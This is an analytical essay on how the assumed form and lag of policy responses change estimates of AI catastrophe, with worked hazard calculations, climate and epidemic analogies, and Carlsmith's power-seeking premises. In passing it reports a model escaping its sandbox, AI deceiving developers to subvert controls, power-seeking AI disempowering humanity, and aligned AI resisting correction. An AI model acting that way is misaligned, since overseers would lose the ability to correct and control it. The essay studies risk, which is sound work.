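# How the assumed form of policy response changes estimates of AI catastrophe

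## Response functions and how they enter a catastrophe estimate

An estimate of AI catastrophe is usually a single percentage, the chance that advanced AI causes some disaster within a stated period. Some forecasters count any event that kills a large share of humanity, while Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Under any definition, the percentage depends partly on what governments and companies do as the danger grows. A legislature might pass a strict licensing law after the first serious accident, tighten its rules a little every year, or argue for five years and then act, and each course gives a different percentage. A forecaster who offers one number has therefore made an assumption, stated or not, about how governments and companies will respond.

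Modellers make their assumption about policy response explicit with a *response function*, a rule that gives the strength of regulation or developer caution for each level of a measured signal.

### From a signal to a probability

The *signal* is what the response reacts to, such as a score on a test of AI capability, a count of accidents, or the risk that officials and voters perceive. The signal rises as AI systems improve or cause harm, and the response function converts it into a response that removes part of the danger. The remaining danger, added up over the period, gives the *headline probability*, the single figure given as the estimate.

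These models express danger as a *hazard rate*: the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the hazard rate over all the months is the *cumulative hazard*, H. In Gan's example the hazard rate is 0.01 a month for a year, so H is 0.12, and

P = 1 - e^(-H) = 1 - e^(-0.12), or about 11 percent.

The result is a little under 12 percent because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely.

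To add a response, write h0 for the hazard rate with no response and r for the fraction of it that the response removes. The remaining hazard rate is

h = h0 × (1 - r).

Suppose that in Gan's example a law takes effect after six months and removes 60 percent of the hazard. H falls to 0.084 and the probability to about 8 percent. If the same law takes effect after nine months, H is 0.102 and the probability is just under 10 percent, so the three-month delay halves the law's benefit.

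The same proportional cut in H reduces a high estimate by a smaller proportion than a low one. A probability of 75 percent, which Gan takes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50 percent, a fall of one third. Halving H in the one-year example lowers the probability from 11 percent to just under 6, a fall of almost half. Forecasters who agree on how much regulation reduces H can therefore disagree about how much it reduces the headline probability.

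Real hazard is unlikely to stay constant, either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development, using a hazard rate that depends on how capable the most advanced AI is, how fast it is advancing, and how much safety knowledge has accumulated. The model starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. It is calibrated so that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months before AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a response that arrives after those months misses nearly all the hazard it could have prevented.

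*Efficacy*, written r_max, is the fraction of the hazard removed when the response is fully on. It depends on the source of the danger as well as on the response. Gan separates *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from *step hazard*, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts but does not stop the state hazard. A slowdown spreads the same capability gains over more months, so the total step hazard up to a given capability stays the same and the total state hazard grows. In this accounting, slowing down helps only if somebody uses the extra time to make the models safer. In the calibration used in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36, an efficacy of 64 percent.

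### The forms

The *functional form* is the shape of the response function. Below, s is the signal and r is again the fraction of hazard removed.

A **step** response has a *trigger*, θ, the signal level at which it switches on:

r(s) = 0 if s is below θ, and r(s) = r_max if s is at or above θ.

A step function describes a parliament that does nothing until a disaster and then passes a full set of regulations at once, or a company that has promised to stop training once its models reach a stated level of capability.

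A **linear** response rises in proportion to the signal, with slope a:

r(s) = a × s, until it reaches r_max.

The cap is necessary because no response can remove more than all of the hazard. An agency whose staff and inspections grow in line with measured risk behaves roughly like this.

A **saturating** response rises and then levels off. One version climbs fastest at the start:

r(s) = r_max × (1 - e^(-s/c)).

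At s = c the response has reached 63 percent of its maximum, and at three times c it has reached 95 percent. The curve fits a government that adopts the cheap and popular measures at the first warnings and finds less and less to add later. The other version is S-shaped:

r(s) = r_max / (1 + e^(-k(s - m))).

Here m is the midpoint, where the response is at half strength, and k sets how sharply the response rises there. This curve describes institutions that tolerate a low level of trouble, act more strongly as evidence mounts, and then reach the limits of their powers.

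The S-curve is convenient because changing its steepness, k, reproduces much of the range between the other shapes. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, uses it to model an institution that punishes deviant behaviour in a simulated population. The institution switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment when k is large, and its response is gradual and roughly proportional when k is small. Itkin justifies the choice partly by precedent in evolutionary game theory and partly by observing that regulators and content moderators often ignore minor deviation and enforce above a critical level.

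The height of Itkin's curve is the probability that the institution acts at all, whereas in the formulas above the height is the strength of the action. The two readings can give different estimates of catastrophe. In the earlier 75 percent case, a response that certainly removes half of the hazard leaves a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, while a response with an even chance of removing all of the hazard or none of it leaves an average chance of 37.5 percent.

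Any of these forms can come with a **delay**. The *lag*, L, is the time between the signal reaching a level and the response taking effect, and it covers measuring, deliberating, legislating and enforcing:

r(t) = r(s(t - L)).

The response at time t is based on conditions L months earlier. If the signal doubles every six months and the lag is a year, regulators always respond to a signal a quarter the size of the current one. For a linear response still below its cap, this is equivalent to cutting the slope to a quarter. For a step response, the lag delays the switch by a year, after which the response is the same as it would be without the lag.

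### Tiered rules are staircases

Written rules usually come in tiers, such as ordinary monitoring up to one threshold, extra testing above it, and a ban on release above a higher one. On a graph, this response is a staircase, which is the sum of several steps. A single stair is the plain step response, and many narrow stairs approximate a line or a curve.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, prove the basic property of such rules, that a higher risk rating never leads to a weaker intervention than a lower one. CENTRY is a proposed system for monitoring a deployed AI. It rates the risk from the AI's data, hardware and models on a scale from 0 to 1 and restricts them accordingly. The theorem assumes that interventions are ranked by strength, that thresholds divide the scale into intervals with one intervention each, and that the interventions never get weaker from one interval to the next.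 The result follows because the higher of two ratings falls either in the same interval as the lower or in a later one.

Banerjee and Raju treat this as a matter of design. People who write a rule can ensure that the response never weakens as estimated risk rises, but a policy that software learns from data may lack this property. Even when the property holds, it offers only a modest guarantee, because the risk estimate may be wrong and the response may be too weak at every level of risk. A lag weakens the guarantee further, because regulators may still be responding to an earlier, lower level of risk after the danger has grown.

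### Capability, harm, and who responds

A capability signal, unlike a harm signal, can rise before anyone is hurt. The same difference appears in prohibitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that a ban on what a system can do implies testing it beforehand, while a ban on a harmful outcome implies incident reporting and liability.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, and found that in most cases both require harm before a reporting duty begins. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The law also sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously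 hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its wording refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding incidents up, so a long series of smaller harms may never reach these thresholds. Gomez and colleagues found one exception to the requirement for confirmed harm, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls.

A policy response triggered by harm can lower the estimated probability of catastrophe only if smaller harms come first. If the catastrophe arrives without a warning accident, the response isn't triggered in time, and its efficacy is irrelevant. A response triggered by capability doesn't depend on a warning accident, but it requires acting on weaker evidence, and it too fails if the tests miss the dangerous ability. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, defend early action by analogy with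 epidemics, where border closures work best before anyone has complete information and may no longer work once the information is complete.

Modellers will rarely find the trigger in the law itself. Kolt and colleagues examined four prominent governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU, and found that all had some means of changing but none specified what information would prompt a change. They reasonably argue that this isn't necessarily a defect, since very detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency, but anyone who models the law still has to guess θ.

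Developers also respond, sometimes to different signals. In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay; the company had decided that its next model required a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to other work, including alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Both responses look like steps,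 but two cases are far too few to establish the form of developers' responses.

A company can act within days and on evidence that no regulator has seen, but its pause covers only its own models. Amodei's essay puts the leading American companies rarely more than a few months apart, so most of the hazard from the others continues. A law reaches every company in its jurisdiction and usually takes longer. It seems better, then, to give the two their own triggers, lags and efficacies than to fold them into one curve. If they remove hazard independently, the remaining hazard rate is

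h = h0 × (1 - r_government) × (1 - r_developer).

### A precedent in climate models

Climate researchers have been putting response functions into their projections for some years. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, give the perceived cost of warming an S-shape, citing society's slow reaction so far and the abrupt changes they expect at higher temperatures. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points*, keep the curve and add a climate tipping point:

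f(T) = f_max / (1 + e^(-ω(T - T_lim))),

where f_max is the highest perceived cost, ω the steepness, and T_lim the temperature at which opinion is most sensitive. The curve changes people's incentive to cut emissions, and they then copy one another at a certain rate. The lag thus grows out of the social process, and no one has to choose a fixed L. In the model of Bury and colleagues, varying the copying rate within plausible limits shifts peak warming by more than 1°C. The choice of signal matters too. Their simulated people normally extrapolate the past ten years of warming into the future; when they react only to the current temperature, they act later and peak warming is considerably higher.

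Beckage and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test of the response function's form in *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change*. They joined a climate model to a model of how people react to extreme heat and ran 766,656 combinations of settings, using three forms of reaction. Without any reaction, warming by 2100 was 4.9°C. It ranged from 3.4 to 6.2°C with a logistic reaction (quick at first, then flat), from 3.4 to 5.9°C with a linear one, and from 3.6 to 5.2°C with a cubic one (weak at first, strong later). Warming could exceed 4.9°C because social norms in the model can also push emissions up. The form was among the strongest influences on the result, but it had almost no effect when people could easily reverse their changes in behaviour, with warming in all those runs between 4.8 and 5.0°C.

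The method of comparison carries over to AI, but the numbers do not, because the hazard may grow much faster and nobody has a century of measurements. The method can be used to find which feature of the response (its form, trigger, lag, efficacy or persistence) most changes the headline probability of an AI catastrophe.

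## One danger path calculated under four forms of response

An invented example can show how much the form of a response matters when everything else stays the same. It follows one hazard path for three years under step, linear and saturating responses, and then delays each response. The numbers are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, so the results are an illustration and not a forecast.

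### The hazard path

With no response at all, the hazard rate doubles every six months for 36 months:

h0(t) = A × 2^(t/6), with t in months.

The constant A sets the scale. A 50 percent chance of catastrophe requires a cumulative hazard H of ln 2, or 0.693, and the cumulative hazard over the period is

∫ from 0 to 36 of A × 2^(t/6) dt = A × (6 / ln 2) × (2^6 - 1) = 545.3 × A.

A is therefore 0.00127. The hazard rate starts at 0.13 percent a month and ends 64 times higher, at 8.1 percent a month. By month t, the share of the cumulative hazard already past is

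G(t) = (2^(t/6) - 1) / 63.

This share is 5 percent after one year, 11 percent after 18 months and 49 percent after 30 months, so about half of the danger falls in the last six months. Climate economists use the same kind of integral. In *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes*, a hazard that rises linearly from 2.5 to 6.7 percent a year gives a cumulative probability of roughly 90 percent over 50 years.

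The signal is measured capability, c, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the 36 months, so c = t/36. Efficacy is 0.8. Every developer complies, and the response doesn't fade.

Let R be the fraction of the cumulative hazard that remains after the response. Because H is ln 2, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 - e^(-R × ln 2) = 1 - 2^(-R).

The probability of catastrophe is 50 percent with no response and 12.9 percent with a full-strength response from the first day (R = 0.2). Every result for this hazard path must lie between those two figures.

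### Three forms without a lag

The **step** response switches on at capability 0.5, which is month 18. The hazard before that month remains in full, and one fifth of the later hazard remains:

R = G(18) + 0.2 × (1 - G(18)) = 0.111 + 0.178 = 0.289, so P = 18.1 percent.

For the other two forms it is easier to integrate over capability than over months. The share of the cumulative hazard per unit of capability is

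g(c) = k × e^(kc) / 63, where k = 6 × ln 2 = 4.159.

The **linear** response removes 0.8c of the hazard at capability c:

R = 1 - 0.8 × ∫ from 0 to 1 of c × g(c) dc = 1 - 0.8 × (64/63 - 1/k) = 1 - 0.8 × 0.775 = 0.380, so P = 23.1 percent.

The **saturating** response removes 0.8(1 - e^(-5c)):

R = 1 - 0.8 × ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 - e^(-5c)) × g(c) dc = 1 - 0.8 × 0.955 = 0.236, so P = 15.1 percent.

The 0.955 is 1 minus the integral of e^(-5c) × g(c), which equals (k/63) × (1 - e^(k-5)) / (5 - k), or 0.045.

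The step response does better than the linear response even though it does nothing for the first half of the period. Only 11 percent of the hazard falls in that half, and the step response works at full strength against the rest. The linear response is at half strength in month 18 and reaches full strength only at the end.

### A lag of twelve months

Twelve months corresponds to a third of the capability scale, so a response with a twelve-month lag depends on c - 1/3 and is zero until c passes 1/3.

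The step now takes effect in month 30:

R = G(30) + 0.2 × (1 - G(30)) = 0.492 + 0.102 = 0.594, so P = 33.7 percent.

For the linear response,

∫ from 1/3 to 1 of (c - 1/3) × g(c) dc = (4/63) × (32/3 - 15/k) = 0.448,

which gives R = 1 - 0.8 × 0.448 = 0.641 and P = 35.9 percent. For the saturating response,

∫ from 1/3 to 1 of (1 - e^(-5(c - 1/3))) × g(c) dc = (4/63) × (15 - k × (1 - e^(2(k-5)/3)) / (5 - k)) = 0.818,

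which gives R = 0.346 and P = 21.3 percent.

| Form | No lag | 12-month lag | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at capability 0.5 | 18.1% | 33.7% | 15.6 |
| Linear, 0.8c | 23.1% | 35.9% | 12.8 |
| Saturating, 0.8(1 - e^(-5c)) | 15.1% | 21.3% | 6.2 |

Under all of these responses, a higher reading never brings a weaker intervention, which is the property Banerjee and Raju prove for tiered rules. The probabilities still range from 15 to 36 percent, so a forecaster can infer little about the level of risk from that property alone.

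For the step, the same formula gives the effect of other lags:

| Lag | Month the step takes effect | Hazard already past | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 18 | 11% | 18.1% |
| 6 months | 24 | 24% | 23.7% |
| 12 months | 30 | 49% | 33.7% |
| 18 months | 36 | 100% | 50.0% |

Each additional six months of lag adds more risk than the previous six, because the hazard is higher by then. With an 18-month lag, the response starts as the period ends and has no effect.

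### Why a higher trigger is equivalent to a longer lag

A step response affects the result only through the month in which it takes effect. That month equals the time the signal takes to reach the trigger plus the lag. In the example, hazard doubles and capability rises by one sixth of its scale every six months. Raising the trigger from 0.5 to 0.667 therefore delays the response by six months, to month 24. Adding six months of lag instead causes the same delay, so the probability is 23.7 percent either way.

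Underestimating capability has the same effect as a lag. If tests put capability one sixth of the scale too low, officials who act promptly at a measured 0.5 are acting at a true 0.667. For the two smooth forms, which have no trigger, a six-month lag shifts the whole curve one sixth of the scale to the right.

More generally, if the hazard rate doubles every D months, a response lag of L months lets it grow by a factor of 2^(L/D). The growth depends on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, not on the lag alone. The hazard rate quadruples during a 12-month lag if it doubles every six months, and during a six-month lag if it doubles every three.

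To estimate how much of the cumulative hazard comes before the response, a forecaster needs both the lag in doublings and the number of doublings left after the trigger. If n doublings separate the trigger from the end of the period, the share is roughly 2^(-(n - L/D)), where L/D is the lag in doublings. In the example n is 3, so about half of the hazard comes before the response if the lag is two doublings, and all of it does if the lag is three. If n were 6, a lag of two doublings would put only about a sixteenth of the hazard before the response.

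*Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a 2026 project of the research programme AI Safety Camp, contains a small model with a similar ratio. The model's limiting force grows in proportion to the gap between AI capacity and the limit. Capacity levels off only if the gap produces new limits faster than capacity accelerates. The other settings change the scale and timing of the curve but not its shape.

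No one has measured the doubling time of catastrophe hazard. Computing power for training has doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s, but hazard need not grow at the same pace. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month within 18 months. It doubles eight times, or once every two and a quarter months on average, so a 12-month lag would span more than five doublings.

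The trigger and the lag are equivalent only while progress keeps a steady pace, because the trigger is a point on the capability scale and the lag is a length of time. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed after month 18, with the same danger attached to each gain in capability. A trigger at 0.667 still gives 23.7 percent, but a six-month lag now covers two doublings and gives 33.7 percent. For anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development, a slow legislature is therefore a bigger concern than a somewhat high threshold.

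### Why the saturating response tolerates delay

The saturating response acts early, while most of the hazard comes late. Without a lag, it removes about half of the hazard by month seven and 65 percent by month 12. With a one-year delay, it reaches 65 percent in month 24, when 76 percent of the cumulative hazard is still to come. Only 5 percent of the cumulative hazard falls in the unprotected first year. With the same delay, the linear response removes 27 percent of the hazard in month 24 and never removes more than 53 percent.

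Most of the gap of more than 12 points in the earlier comparison arises because the step at 0.5 starts so late. A step with its trigger at 0.32 gives 15.1 percent without a lag, the same as the saturating response. With a 12-month lag, that step gives 23.2 percent and the saturating response gives 21.3, so the difference in shape accounts for only about 2 points. A step at 0.2 would do better than the saturating response both without a lag (13.9 percent) and with one (19.0 percent).

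This is consistent with the climate simulations by Beckage and colleagues, in which the early-acting logistic form produced most of the extreme results in both directions because an early response has more time to change the outcome.

The tolerance for delay in the AI example depends on the hazard growing exponentially, or at least being concentrated near the end, and on the signal rising well before the hazard does. Capability is the signal here, and it reaches one third of its scale when 95 percent of the hazard is still to come. Such an early response is a demanding assumption politically, because governments and companies would have to remove half of the hazard in month seven, when the hazard rate is still below 0.3 percent a month and there may be no accident to point to.

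Capability may also rise late, as in Gan's scenario, where it takes 15 of the 18 months to reach the halfway mark. A step response with an efficacy of 0.8, triggered at that mark, would cut Gan's 75 percent to 43 percent if immediate, but a three-month lag would leave the full 75 percent. On the same path, the saturating response gives about 32 percent without a lag and about 40 percent with a three-month lag. The saturating response keeps most of its advantage, but a lag of three months, rather than 18, is now enough to make the step response useless.

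The assumption of full compliance affects the level of every result but not the order of the forms. If developers not covered by the rules account for a quarter of the hazard at every moment, efficacy falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The saturating response then gives 25.6 percent without a lag and 29.8 percent with a one-year lag, and the step response gives 27.6 and 38.2 percent.

Changing the 50 percent starting point doesn't affect the order either, since R doesn't depend on it. Starting from 10 percent, the step, linear and saturating responses leave risks of 3.0, 3.9 and 2.5 percent without a lag. Likewise, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how AI companies divide their computing power, changing the starting probability alters the levels of risk but not the comparisons between policies, as long as a pause still removes the same proportion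 of the hazard.

### Early hazard and incident signals

Some changes do alter the order of the forms of response. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the timing of danger by q, the share of the cumulative hazard that falls in the upper half of the capability scale. If hazard grows exponentially with capability, k = 2 × ln(q / (1 - q)). In the example q is 8/9, and in Gan's scenario it is 3/4.

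At q = 1/2 the hazard is constant. The step and linear responses both give 34.0 percent, because each removes 0.4 of the hazard on average, and the saturating response gives 22.0 percent. When q is below one half, most of the danger comes early. This could happen if the first capable systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them and later safety research makes their successors safer. At q = 1/9 the hazard halves every six months, the mirror image of the original path, and g(1 - c) replaces g(c) in the integrals. The linear response now gives a lower probability than the step, 43.4 percent compared with 46.8 percent. The saturating response still gives the lowest, 32.6 percent, but a year's lag raises it to 46.5 percent. Delay affected this response least on the original path but affects it most here, because three quarters of the hazard falls in the first year.

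The results also change if the response depends on harm. Suppose minor accidents accumulate in proportion to the hazard, and the response depends on the number so far as a fraction of the number expected by month 36. This signal equals G(t), which stays low for most of the period and reaches one half only in month 30. Equal increases in the signal correspond to equal shares of the hazard, so the results without a lag match those for constant hazard. With a one-year lag, officials see less than a quarter of the accidents that have occurred so far.

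| Case (no lag → 12-month lag) | Step | Linear | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard, capability signal | 18.1 → 33.7% | 23.1 → 35.9% | 15.1 → 21.3% |
| Falling hazard, capability signal | 46.8 → 49.6% | 43.4 → 48.7% | 32.6 → 46.5% |
| Rising hazard, accident signal | 34.0 → 50.0% | 34.0 → 46.8% | 22.0 → 37.7% |

With an accident signal, the lag makes the saturating response 16 points worse, compared with 6 points with a capability signal. The step at one half no longer has any effect, because it is triggered in month 30 and the one-year lag delays it until after the period ends.

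This version still assumes that accidents arrive smoothly. In reality there may be none before the catastrophe. Suppose instead that minor accidents occur at random, at w times the unmitigated hazard rate of catastrophe, and that the first one immediately triggers a response with efficacy 0.8. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 - 2^(-(1+w)) - w × 2^(-0.2) × (1 - 2^(-(w+0.8))) / (w + 0.8).

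The second term is the chance of getting through the period with neither an accident nor a catastrophe, and the third is the chance of surviving after an accident triggers the response. If accidents are as frequent as catastrophes (w = 1), P is 40.5 percent. If they are three times as frequent, P is 30.0 percent, and a one-year lag raises it to 43.2 percent. Accidents have to be about 13 times as frequent as catastrophes before this response does as well as a prompt step at capability 0.5.

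The formula also assumes that the first accident always leads to action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an appropriate response. A forecaster who accepts this should put most of the weight on results near 50 percent for any response that begins only after harm occurs.

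### Whether published AI models make this comparison

As of December 2026, no published model of AI risk appears to vary the form of society's response in this way and give the resulting probability of catastrophe, though several come close in some respects.

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, models regulation as an S-curve and varies its start date and roll-out time. The model measures "social burden", the gap between the spread of the technology and the coverage of the rules, added up over time. Starting a year earlier reduces this burden by 64.2 percent, and shortening the roll-out from two years to one reduces it by 30.3 percent. Kim presents this as evidence for acting early, but much of the difference between the two reductions follows from how the model is set up. The midpoint of the curve is the start date plus half the roll-out time, so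 starting a year earlier moves it twice as far as cutting a year from the roll-out. The timing of the rules is also set in advance, so they would arrive on the same date however dangerous AI became.

Itkin's adjustable S-curve with a lag is the right kind of function, but the model's output is whether behaviour settles or oscillates, and it has no hazard rate to convert into a probability. The AI Safety Camp model follows a chain from capability through harm and public grievance to regulation, with losses and delays along the way. Its builders left varying the settings systematically to future work.

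Models that calculate catastrophe risk or safe rates of progress treat the rule as a regulator's choice. Gan compares six rules and assumes that companies follow them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) derives an adaptive limit on how fast a technology may advance as society learns about its dangers, and proves that the limit works under a wide range of assumptions about companies' learning and preferences. It also acknowledges that policy action may never come even if it is warranted. An estimate of catastrophe needs the probability of that failure to act, which a model of the best rule doesn't provide.

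Epidemiologists, who face the same problem when people become cautious as infections rise, have gone further. Ward, Deardon and Deeth (2023), in *A Framework for Incorporating Behavioural Change into Individual-Level Spatial Epidemic Models*, compared four forms of this response, called "alarm functions". One is a threshold, and another has the same formula as the saturating response above. They simulated epidemics under each form and then fitted every form to every epidemic. Even the wrong alarm function usually described an epidemic much better than a model in which behaviour never changes. The three smooth forms gave similar results. The threshold produced more variable epidemics, which were harder to fit even with the correct model, and Ward and colleagues suggest that the choice between a threshold and a smooth curve may matter more than the choice among smooth curves. *Bayesian Modeling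 of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) reports that the form also affects timing. A higher maximum alarm delays the peak of infections under a threshold or an S-shaped response, while a faster-growing power curve leaves the date of the first peak unchanged.

The AI illustration supports Ward and colleagues' view that leaving out the response matters. The estimate is 50 percent with no response and 15 to 23 percent under the three forms without a lag. The illustration gives less support to the idea that smooth forms are interchangeable. With a year's lag, the linear and saturating responses are nearly 15 percentage points apart, further than either is from the step. These two smooth curves differ greatly in how early they act, whereas the epidemiologists could fit their curves to the same outbreak, which makes the curves more alike. In one test, they fitted each model to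 the first eight time points of an epidemic and forecast the rest. Climate researchers have decades of extreme weather to study, but *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) still describes the functional form that links such events to public action as unknown. AI catastrophe has no comparable record, so forecasters have to choose the form by judgement.

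## Expert estimates that put society's response into one probability

In many published estimates of AI catastrophe, the forecaster divides the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The forecaster does not choose a form of policy response, so anything governments and companies do can affect the estimate only by lowering one of those probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the method in enough detail to show where the response enters the calculation.

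### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that make plans, understand what it takes to gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. Carlsmith worries that such systems will seek power nobody intended them to have. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

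| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
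| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 percent, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. With low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

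Society's response affects three of the premises, though none is about policy. Under premise 3, regulation, liability and public backlash make risky systems less attractive to deploy. Premise 4 depends partly on "warning shots", cases in which weaker systems misbehave and people stop them. Carlsmith expects a good number of these, so a trillion-dollar failure could happen only if society did not respond to them adequately. Under premise 5, the world may still recover control after the damage.

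Carlsmith argues that frightening failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and even global bans, citing the retreat from nuclear power and the avoidance of human cloning as precedents. But noticing a problem doesn't solve it, more capable systems may hide their misbehaviour better, and reckless developers may carry on regardless. Rapid progress would also leave less time to act. The calculation includes all of this in the 65 percent and 40 percent estimates, without specifying what would trigger a response, how long it would take or how well it would work.

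*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an even shorter chain:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 - p3) × p4.

Here p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it takes over, p3 that it is misaligned, and p4 that an aligned AI nonetheless resists correction. Policy has no separate term, so a forecaster who expects governments to prevent a takeover has to lower p2.

### How far the reviewers disagreed

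Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Ten of them gave definite figures for both premises 4 and 5. The last column is the product of the two figures.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
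| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *40%* | *26%* |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Much of this disagreement is about the response, though both premises also depend on how capable and how badly misaligned the systems are. Kokotajlo doubted that suitable warning shots would come or that civilisation would respond well. Another reviewer, Soares, who merged the later premises into one, expected society to waste any warnings it got. The first anonymous reviewer expected warning shots and corrective feedback to prevent large failures. Nanda recommended making warning shots a separate variable.

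Aschenbrenner and the anonymous reviewer were both optimistic about correction, and the products of their probabilities are close, at 13 and 9 percent. Aschenbrenner expressed this optimism in the answer to premise 5 and the anonymous reviewer in the answer to premise 4, so comparing only their answers to premise 5 would make the anonymous reviewer look like one of the pessimists.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith reports their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). They were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises, and the product of those three is 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21. The superforecasters gave 25 percent for premise 4, 5 percent for premise 5 and 40 percent for premise 6, and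 their overall estimate was 1 percent. Compared with Carlsmith, they thought it more likely that people would face dangerous systems that are tempting to deploy, and far less likely that the damage would go uncorrected.

### A fixed factor assumes a speed of progress

Premise 5 is a fixed factor, but the right value for it depends on how fast AI advances. The table shows how much, using the earlier step response, which has a trigger halfway up the capability scale and a 12-month lag. Only the time AI takes to cross that scale changes, and a given gain in capability adds the same danger in every case.

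| Months to cross the scale | Month the response takes effect | Cumulative hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 48 | 61% |
| 48 | 36 | 53% |
| 36 | 30 | 41% |
| 30 | 27 | 28% |
| 18 | 21 (too late) | 0% |

A forecaster who assumed a 36-month crossing would estimate that this response removes 41 percent of the hazard. If the crossing takes 18 months, the response removes none of it, and the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent instead of 34 percent. Forecasters who learn that AI is advancing faster usually change the timeline premise first. If they leave the later premises unchanged, their estimates still include the benefit of a law that would now come after the catastrophe.

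Dangerous systems could arrive earlier than the forecaster expected and then improve at the expected pace. But if they arrived in 2030 instead of 2050, legislators would have 20 fewer years to prepare, so the forecaster would probably still need to revise premise 5.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2 percent by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether warning events would bring protective rules in time. The difference between the estimates can't be attributed to lost response time alone, because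 AI is also much more capable in the rapid scenario.

Conditional figures like these are easy to update. For every ten percentage points of probability that a forecaster moves from the slow scenario to the rapid one, the estimated risk by 2100 rises by 0.8 points. *Introducing LEAP* reports that when the panel started, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

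### Correlation, double counting and averages

Premises 4 and 5 both depend on the quality of institutions, so they are correlated. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak. If they are strong, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure is 40 percent, and the chance that such a failure ends in disempowerment is 15 percent. If they are weak, the chances are 90 and 65 percent. The averages are Carlsmith's 65 and 40 percent, whose product is 26 percent. The actual chance of both is

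(0.40 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.65) / 2 = 0.32,

because most of the failures happen where institutions are weak. Given premise 4, the correct figure for premise 5 is 50 percent, and the overall estimate rises from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

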